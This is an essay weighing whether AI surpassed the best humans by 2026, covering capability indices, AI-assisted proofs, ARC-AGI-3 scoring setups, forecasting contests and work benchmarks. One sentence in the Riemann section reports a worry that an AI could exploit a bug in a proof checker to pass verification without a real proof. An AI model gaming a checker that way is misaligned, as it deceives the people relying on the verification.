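Artificial Analysis combines ten benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. GPT-5.2 scored 73 on the index around the turn of the year, according to Aigazine's *Google's Gemini 3 hits 73 points*, but 51 in February. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced three benchmarks on which the best models had little room left to improve. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 had already reached 97% on one of them, the 2025 edition of a mathematics competition.

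Scores are therefore comparable only within one version of the index. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 57, ahead of Opus 4.6 with 53 and GPT-5.2 with 51. Claude Opus 5 took first place in July with 61. In November, Gemini 4 Neon also scored 61 but came third, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If Artificial Analysis used the same version throughout, the best score rose by more than ten points between January and November.

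The best models improved a lot on both indices, but the indices don't always rank the same model first. In July, Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 5 first, while Epoch AI scored it 0.9 points behind Fable 5, well within the margin of error.

### Why a record is not a lead over people

The overall reading compares one AI's average with every person's. The indices estimate the AI's average for the kinds of thinking their benchmarks cover, but they don't measure people. Epoch AI fits its index only to the scores of AI models. If it added 100 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty, the formula would predict the same results, so a score of 174 has meaning only relative to other models' scores. It can't be read as an IQ, because 100 on this scale is the score of MPT-30B, a small model from 2023, rather than the average person's.

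If the best all-round thinker alive would score 165 on the index, AI passed that person between June and September 2026, and the Davos forecast came true early. If that person would score 200, AI is still 26 points short. It would get there in September 2028 at the old trend, or in February 2028 at the pace of 2026, too late even for Musk's outer date. All of Epoch AI's published scores are consistent with both cases.

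Chess ratings have the same limitation. If chess programs had only ever played each other, their ratings would show which program was the strongest, but not whether it would beat the human world champion.

*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tries to add people to the index by treating nine groups, from average adults to committees of experts, as extra test-takers. A single scale doesn't work well for them. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. Under Epoch AI's formula, whoever has the higher capability should do better on every benchmark, so one number each for people and models can't describe both patterns. The Lab did fit a version with one scale, but only after removing eight benchmarks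 that people find easy, and removing those favours AI.

The Lab's main version therefore has four scales. These were the results in late August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out:

- *Scientific knowledge and reasoning*: the best models were above every human group. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and experts 43%. The Lab warns that such tests reward breadth of recall more than the ability to do research.
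- *Agentic capabilities*, meaning long tasks such as software projects: the best models were about level with skilled generalists, the Lab's term for capable people without specialist training in the subject.
- *Fluid intelligence*, meaning abstract puzzles: the best models were probably above average adults but below experts. If the trend continues, they will overtake experts in spring 2027 and the top human performers in mid-2028.
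- *Older question-answering tests*: people were ahead, but only of older models, because nobody had run these tests on the newest ones.

On these figures, no AI had clearly met the overall reading by August, and the answer depended on the weights, as it does for any AI with uneven abilities. The figures are also fragile, because only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the Lab had to assume in advance that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. In four of its ten runs, the best models ranked below the average adult on fluid intelligence. The puzzle results are probably the most out of date, given GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 a few days later.

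A usable human reference score would require the same people to take many different benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, and a person would need at least as many. Existing human baselines usually come from different people on each test, with chemists answering the chemistry questions and biologists answering the biology questions. An "expert" score based on these results represents a group of specialists rather than any one person.

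The anchor would also need exceptionally able people, benchmarks hard enough that neither they nor the AI get everything right, and tests of abilities that benchmarks mostly neglect, such as learning a job over several weeks. Recruiting even fifty such people for several days of tests would be expensive, but far cheaper than training a frontier model.

### Where Grok stands

Musk's models were well behind the leaders. Epoch AI's table includes three versions of Grok from 2026: Grok 4.20 (released on 17 February) scored 152.1, Grok 4.3 Beta (17 April) scored 149.2, and Grok 4.5 (8 July) scored 153.9. Fable 5, which held the record in July, scored 8.6 points more than Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 scored between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, which had set records in November and December 2025, so Grok was about seven months behind.

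At the time of the Davos talk, the highest-scoring Grok in the table was Grok 4, about 8 points below the record. Grok improved by 7 points in the following months, but so did the best models, and Grok didn't catch up.

On 8 July, Grok 4.5 put xAI in fourth place among developers, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By 2 August, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta had released models with higher scores, which pushed xAI down to eighth. DeepSeek and Meta were each ahead of xAI by less than half a point, far too little to be meaningful, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 was ahead by more than three points.

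Musk himself said on 10 November that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (International Business Times UK, 2026). Anthropic had released the more capable Fable 5.2 a day earlier. Musk also predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, so by 10 February 2027 at the latest. Grok 5 does not appear to have come out by 6 December, and that prediction is still open.

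Musk's Davos forecast was about AI in general, so it doesn't depend on Grok's rank. He was right if any model, such as Fable 5.2 or an unreleased OpenAI model, is smarter than any human, even if Grok ranks eighth.

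## Where AI outdid the best human experts

In 2026, general-purpose AI models solved problems that the best specialists had failed to solve for decades. One of them, working with a mathematician, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. These results are the best evidence that Musk's forecast came true on the some-tasks reading, which only requires AI to beat the best people at some demanding intellectual tasks. Chess programs had met that standard long before Davos, but the new models can do much more, which makes it more tempting to conclude that they are smarter than any human overall.

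Open problems also avoid the main weakness of the capability indices, which don't compare AI with people. If a problem has been famous for eighty years, we already know that people have tried and failed to solve it.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. A grid with a spacing of a fifth of a unit gives about 6n, because each point well inside it is one unit away from 12 others. These include the point five steps to the right and the point three steps right and four steps up, since 3² + 4² = 5².

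Erdős showed that grids of this kind, with the spacing adjusted to n, give more pairs than any fixed multiple of n once n is large enough. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the largest possible number of pairs was n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For infinitely many values of n, its proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. OpenAI (2026) reports that Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. Although δ is small, it doesn't shrink as n grows, so the ratio of pairs in the new arrangements to pairs in the earlier grid arrangements grows without limit.

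The model extended the grid idea. Points on a grid correspond to complex numbers, and each step between two points one unit apart corresponds to a number of length 1 in the same system, so more numbers of length 1 mean more such pairs. Any single system of this kind has too few of these numbers to refute Erdős's conjecture. The model therefore used an infinite series of ever larger systems, in which the count of these numbers grows exponentially. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) identify this as a new ingredient and add that the proof relies crucially on earlier ideas from human number theorists.

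Noga Alon, a leading specialist, believes every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. But perhaps most experts believed the conjecture and so had less reason to look for a counterexample.

OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. Staff gave it a collection of Erdős problems, including this one, and it produced the proof in one go. People then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the write-up. Outside mathematicians checked the argument, and nine of them, including Alon, published a shorter version. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes another of the nine, Daniel Litt, who called the proof the first autonomously produced AI result that he found exciting in itself.

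### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length by adding, subtracting and multiplying. Suppose such a map stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere. The map is then reversible near any given point. The conjecture says the map is also reversible as a whole, so two different inputs never give the same output. A spiral staircase shows why this isn't obvious. Someone watching from directly above can follow each small step you take, but can't tell from your position alone which floor you are on.

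On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample to a decades-old conjecture, which he had found with Claude Fable 5. The counterexample refutes the conjecture for lists of three or more numbers. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem and that several independent mathematicians have verified the result.

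A mathematician can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by computing one determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, notes that this one is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. That matters because trying billions of formulas is closer to what a calculator does than to what we call intelligence. When mathematicians used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases in the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, they did not conclude that the computer was smarter than they were.

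### Two million-dollar problems

Prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula predicts roughly how many there are up to any limit. Up to one million, the formula gives about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, so the error is 130. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that such errors always stay small, below about 550 for one million.

Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Riemann connected the irregular pattern of the primes to what is now called the zeta function. Riemann hypothesized that all of the function's important zeros, the inputs at which its value is zero, lie on a single line.

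In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt still improved on a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this minimum to 67.2%. Even 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and a few exceptions would not change the percentage. The paper names Claude as its author and credits Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

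On 20 November, Alpöge released a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that he had the idea of combining two approaches that had worked together in a simpler setting, and guided the work to the right place to try them. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", with dozens of steps that amazed him. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* comments that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of its human guide.

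Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had already vetted it.
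- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The community used several checkers in case one had a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a worry that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen an AI try this without being asked. He wrote one of two checkers that come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false argument.

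The hypothesis is therefore proved, but specialists don't yet understand the proof. One told Quanta that Alpöge's short outline reads as if an insane person wrote it, and that the Lean code is the only reason to take it seriously.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Quanta Magazine explains that mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow some tiny part of a fluid to begin flowing infinitely quickly. In September, OpenAI announced that its internal model had proved that they do. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* says that only one of the seven problems had been solved before.

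The Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence that AI outdid people, because experts were working on the same problem at the same time. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working with Alpöge, made his own announcement twelve hours before OpenAI's. Mathematicians had also been spreading rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof, and the company denied all the allegations. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's on 20 November.

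### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The unreleased model that wrote them had tried about 4,000 problems, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly 9%. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a slightly different count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

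OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of all the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

The 9% success rate was on open problems, none of which people had solved. The 372 include partial progress as well as full solutions, and open problems differ in how much effort people have put into them. Thousands of mathematicians have thought about the Riemann hypothesis, while perhaps three people have seriously tried to answer a question at the end of a specialist paper. At least some of the problems were well known, since Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, mentions that one of the manuscripts was about the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of Riemann's.

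### A faster algorithm for networks

Suppose a company wants to connect a group of towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that joins all the towns is a *minimum spanning tree*. For a century, computer scientists have had good ways to find one, but they lacked a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links. A method from the 1990s was that fast but relied on random choices. In 2000, Bernard Chazelle came extremely close to that speed without them.

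On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that meets both conditions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses their paper in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they verified, simplified and clarified the argument themselves. Their account is believable because researchers usually gain from claiming more credit for themselves.

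### Tests against groups of experts

An open problem shows only what people have failed to do, under conditions nobody controlled. Three studies from 2026 compared AI's results with experts' work on tasks chosen in advance.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions.

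A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, so the best experts could solve most of them. The study is therefore better evidence of the model's speed, price and reliability than of superior ability. An expert might need up to ten working weeks for all 50 problems, while the model's answers cost less than $150 in total. The corrected solutions are the best evidence of superior ability, because the model was right where the people who wrote the original solutions were wrong.

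*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 chooses experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions, so the test measured research judgement rather than programming. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, so it needed less than half as much computing for the same progress.

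This comparison is stricter than one with any single expert, because a different person could be the best on each task. But 24 people are a small sample, and the best researchers in the field may not have been among them. The lead is also recent. AI's efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a 2.3-fold lead is less than four months of progress.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

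This study is important because persuasion is a social skill, unlike mathematics, and a computer can't check whether an argument will persuade someone. But persuading people is only one part of understanding them. A bad argument can raise a lot of money, and a good canvasser is not necessarily a good judge of character or a good mediator.

### Does solving open problems make an AI smarter?

A supporter of the Davos forecast could argue from these results in two steps:

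1. If an AI solves problems in a field that the best people could not solve, it is more intelligent than they are in that field.
2. If an AI is more intelligent than the best people in enough fields, it is smarter than any human.

The first premise is too strong if success on one problem is enough. In 2013, Yitang Zhang, then a little-known lecturer, proved a result about gaps between prime numbers that leading specialists had failed to reach. The proof did not make him a better number theorist than all of them. Repeated success on varied problems is much better evidence of greater ability, and AI had many such successes in 2026.

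Even with 4,000 tries, a model can't find a long proof by guessing, because almost every random sequence of steps is wrong. But a success is weaker evidence of depth when the model has tried many problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports on an older AI system, AlphaEvolve, which a team of mathematicians tried on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, noted that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it could cover dozens of problems. Breadth doesn't explain the result on the unit distance conjecture, because experts had already spent far more than a few months on it.

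The objection that we see a selection of successes is harder to answer. AI companies publicise the problems their models solve, and failures rarely make news. Open problems also favour AI, because it can't lose to people on a problem that nobody has solved. We can't learn which tasks people do better from a list of solved problems, however long it gets.

The Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as a selected example, because people had named it as a test of AI in advance. Häggström recalls that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, writes that before the Riemann result it was reasonable to ask whether the famous problems AI solved just happened to be easy for it.

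Able people had failed to solve the hypothesis for 167 years, which is the best measure of how difficult it was for people. Some people responded to the solution by saying the hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. In one sense it was, because the solution came much sooner than predicted. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus for a solution was 2035, and a month before that Tao had suggested 2050, according to Häggström.

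Another objection is that people chose the problems and steered the work. The steering matters much more than the choice, since anyone can find a list of famous problems. Alpöge picked the ideas to combine and where to apply them, so the Riemann proof shows that one mathematician with an AI could do what no mathematician had done alone, but not that the AI could have done it without him.

The unit distance proof is better evidence of what AI can do alone, although the model used a lot of human mathematics. Fields Medalist Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, also says that the model drew on human work, but he thinks no human should get credit for the solution itself. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and they still get credit for what they add.

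Outsiders often can't tell how much the AI added. In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts complains that authors disclose far too little about how they used AI. She wants a full methods section, as in other sciences, rather than just a statement of which model proved which lemma.

People also check the results. A referee can confirm a proof without being as clever as the person who found it, so checking alone doesn't count against the AI. It does count if the AI can't tell its good arguments from its bad ones, because knowing when you are wrong is part of being smart. Idrissi (2026), a mathematician who uses AI models a lot, writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that they still need considerable supervision. When one produces a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find the flaws and then reads it critically himself. An AI that writes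 its proofs in Lean needs less of this help, because a program can reject the bad steps.

The last objection is that most of these fields have answers that are easy to check, which helps developers train AI on them. Even Yudkowsky, who finds the Riemann proof alarming, expects its methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That includes a great deal, but not judging whether a novel is good or whether a manager should trust a new supplier. The persuasion study is only a partial exception, because researchers can count donations.

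The same limit applies in mathematics. A good proof explains why a theorem is true, and no program can score the explanation. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance proof, asked whether they had learned anything new about the problem from it. OpenAI quotes his answer, "a moderated yes". It is too early to answer the same question about the Riemann proof, which runs to 17 million lines.

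### Which reading the results support

After these objections, the first premise still holds for a good part of mathematics and some of computer science. The second premise fails because "enough fields" leaves open how much each field should count. A university may count number theory, geometry and algebra as separate fields, but they draw on much the same abilities. Of the ten faculties on Burnell and colleagues' list, these results are a demanding test of reasoning and problem solving, but they test social cognition only a little and don't test learning a job over several weeks.

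An AI that equals or beats the best person tested in three of the ten faculties scores 100 in each of those three. To pass the sample criterion for the overall reading, which counts the weakest faculty twice, it would still need about 66 in each of the other seven, or two thirds of the way from the average adult to the best person. An AI could be at that level in those seven, but proving theorems would not show it, however many it proved.

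A supporter can reply that abilities go together, so an AI that can prove such theorems is probably strong elsewhere too. AI benchmark scores share a common factor, which gives this reply some support. But the reply turns the second premise into a prediction about the AI's other abilities, and testing those abilities directly is a better way to check it.

The some-tasks reading is much easier to satisfy. Its sample criterion requires one general-purpose AI to succeed on three such tasks, in different specialties and without human help. The Riemann proof doesn't count, because Alpöge steered it. The unit distance proof and the spanning tree algorithm each count as one task, but for different models. OpenAI's October release probably meets the criterion by itself, since one model made progress on hundreds of problems, mostly from a single prompt. The judges would still need to confirm that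 three of its full solutions cost at most $10,000 each.

AI has therefore satisfied the some-tasks reading. Chess programs had already done so before Davos, but the new results are far more impressive. They make the overall reading more plausible than it was in January, but don't establish it. They also can't establish the every-task reading, which fails if people are still better at even one intellectual task.

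## Where people still matched or beat AI

People are still better than AI at some intellectual tasks, so Musk's forecast has not yet come true if it means that AI beats people at every such task. The clearest example is paid freelance work. Many of the other low scores that people cite against AI are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody knows what a person would have scored.

An AI score below 100% shows that people are ahead only if they did better on the same tasks with similar time, tools and information. An AI that gets 49% on an exam, for example, is ahead if good candidates get 30%. If the forecast is read as covering every task, one expert who reliably beats the AI at a task is enough to show that people are ahead on it.

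### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of small two-dimensional games that come without instructions. Each game has several levels, and the player has to make moves and watch what changes on the screen to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games are new and abstract, so a model can't rely on having read about them.

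Before the launch, the foundation paid about 500 members of the public to play. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation did not choose them for their skill at puzzles. Each got $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game completed, and attempted about nine games. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that people solved each game, not that any one person solved them all.

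For each level, the foundation used the median number of moves among players who finished it as the human baseline. If that median is 40 moves, an AI that needs 80 loses credit, and one that never finishes the level gets none. To score close to 100%, an AI has to finish nearly every level about as efficiently as the typical person who finished it.

An ordinary person would score much less than the human baseline, because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

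The best AI score rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| Early June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

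The standard scores for the two November models come from Mowshowitz's reviews. ARC Prize lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the setup in the same row, but 97.7% is too high to be the standard score.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the two test setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, it also keeps its private reasoning between moves and condenses a long history to reuse its earlier work.

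OpenAI argued for the adapted setup in July. At the time, the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses the new settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex.

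ARC Prize replied that a single setup without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard setup. After GPT-6 Astra came out, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that OpenAI had declared the AGI era based on a score that fell 37 points in the benchmark's own software.

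Although the standard setup is better for ranking models against one another, the adapted one is better for comparing AI with people. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, and it would be unfair to test a person by erasing that memory after every turn. The two settings are also general features of OpenAI's products rather than aids built for these games, so they satisfy the rule that a developer may use any general-purpose setup.

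GPT-6 Astra's results support this view. With the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the level of reasoning effort the testers selected. With the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, including none. The standard setup therefore mostly measured how well the model coped with losing its memory.

Other setups give the AI too much help. According to Particle News' *ARC-AGI-3 launch exposes sharp gap between humans and top AI models*, a group at Duke University used custom software at the March launch to raise a Claude model's score on one game from 0.25% to 97.1%. ARC Prize also let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code, and the model built maze solvers and planning programs for particular games. The human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

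With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, and acknowledges that it didn't. Even the standard scores of 70.3% and 79% are well above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, although that estimate seems to be for the public games and the official scores are for a different set.

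ARC-AGI-3 is no longer a counterexample to the every-task reading, but it doesn't support that reading either. The human baseline is the median number of moves among people who finished a level, so about half of them needed that many or fewer, and the published comparison doesn't show how the model did against those who needed the fewest. People also remain much cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, if the test set still had the 55 games it had in June, while a human tester cost roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

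### Forecasting

The best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people, but nobody has shown that they are better. The result that looks most like a victory for AI came in September 2026, when AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. No AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In the previous contest, people took the top two places and an AI came third.

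A contest like this has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on who wins. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) recorded the standings on 20 August, when a bot was first with 661 points and people were second and third with 621 and 588. A few results in the following weeks were enough to change the order.

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. In the May to August 2026 round, the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier they had led by 20 points.

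Wilson gives the gap a *p-value* of 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The professionals' lead is therefore no evidence that either team is better, or that the two are exactly equal. In the spring round, the professionals led by 1.25 points, and *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% interval from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. The result would establish that AI is superior only if the whole interval were on the bots' side.

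The individual results are somewhat better for people. When Wilson ranked all the forecasters separately, professionals took the first four places. With 274 bots and only ten professionals, the bots had many more chances to come first by luck. The bots weren't independent of one another, and many were weak, so the ranking doesn't prove that the best professionals are ahead, but it makes it hard to claim that an AI has beaten them all. The round ended in August, before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out.

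A second comparison, ForecastBench, gives a similar result. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. An independent analysis, *The copier line*, agrees that the numbers fit a tie better than a clear AI lead. But it notes that forecasters on part of the test can see a market's estimate before they answer, and that 442 of 527 did worse than that estimate while none demonstrably beat it. An AI can therefore score well by copying the market, a collective judgement that includes human traders.

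Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, disputes that AI now matches them. In *Not So Fast*, the company writes that AI has not equalled its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also points out that contest questions have to be short-term so that the answers are known before the contest ends. An AI that is good at predicting next month's events could be worse at predicting those of the next decade, and it will take years to find out.

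Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, takes the more favourable view that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. But he says its ability is still uncertain on some other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. He also says the strongest AI forecasters are usually specialised systems from start-ups, with general models about six months behind. The every-task reading would require one general system to forecast this well and also be the best at everything else.

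### Professional work

AI often scores low on tests of work tasks, but most of these tests lack a human score for comparison. Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, reports that the best agent passed 26.2% of tasks in June 2026 and that the average on the hardest tier was 2.6%. Newer models have since done better. No single professional would pass all the tasks either, because they range from agriculture to computational mathematics. We can't tell how far AI was behind specialists without knowing how often they pass the tasks in their own fields.

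FrontierCode has the same problem. It tests whether an AI can fix a real issue in a software project well enough for the project's *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes to accept. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says more than 20 maintainers helped build the first version, at about 40 hours per task. The AI's code has to pass hidden tests, and graders also compare it with a list of the maintainers' requirements. These requirements cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's style and conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

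Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, in October 2026. In November Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. There appears to be no published human score for version 2.0, so it is unclear whether a competent programmer would do better.

In an experiment reported in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI and 47 changes written by people that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of the human changes, so even good human code may fall well short of 100% when somebody reviews it a second time.

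If people also scored 68% on FrontierCode, Fable 5.2 would be at 72% of the human level rather than 49%. But the 68% approval rate comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The tasks and grading also differ, and a fixed list of requirements is probably more consistent than a maintainer's opinion on the day. People are probably still ahead on FrontierCode, but the published figures don't prove it.

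The Remote Labor Index gives much better evidence because it compares AI's work with a human's. A professional had already completed each of its freelance projects, and evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. In July 2026, the best AI succeeded on 16.1% of projects. An ordinary paid professional did better on the other 84%, and the every-task reading requires AI to beat even the best professional.

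This result is five months old and predates GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how quickly such a figure can go out of date. But the best score on the index took nine months to rise from 2.5% to 16.1%. Even if the newest models had tripled it since July, they would still fail on about half the projects.

AI may fail these projects partly because it is clumsy with design software, not because it lacks intelligence. Clauday reports that models on Agents' Last Exam typed commands instead of using graphical programs, even when the task called for them. But an animator also has to see that a character's walk looks wrong and decide how to fix it. That takes visual judgement, which belongs in any comparison of human and AI intelligence.

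AI is also less reliable on long jobs. If a job has 20 steps, the AI gets each one right 97% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, it will finish the job correctly only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). METR's 14.5-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is for a success rate of only 50%. People also make mistakes, but they often notice them before handing over the work.

A high benchmark score doesn't rule out such failures. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and its users' complaints on the same day.

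### New methods in mathematics

People still led AI in mathematics as late as June. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported that the best model solved 6 of 10 previously unseen problems in a test called First Proof, and concluded that AI fell short of top mathematicians. People have probably lost that lead since, given the open problems that AI solved in the following months.

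A more recent limit concerns *elliptic curves*, which are equations such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5, since 27 − 2 = 25. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another solution in fractions. You can keep drawing lines through the solutions you have and never run out of new ones. For this equation, every solution in fractions comes from the first one, so mathematicians say the curve has *rank* 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting solutions, and so on.

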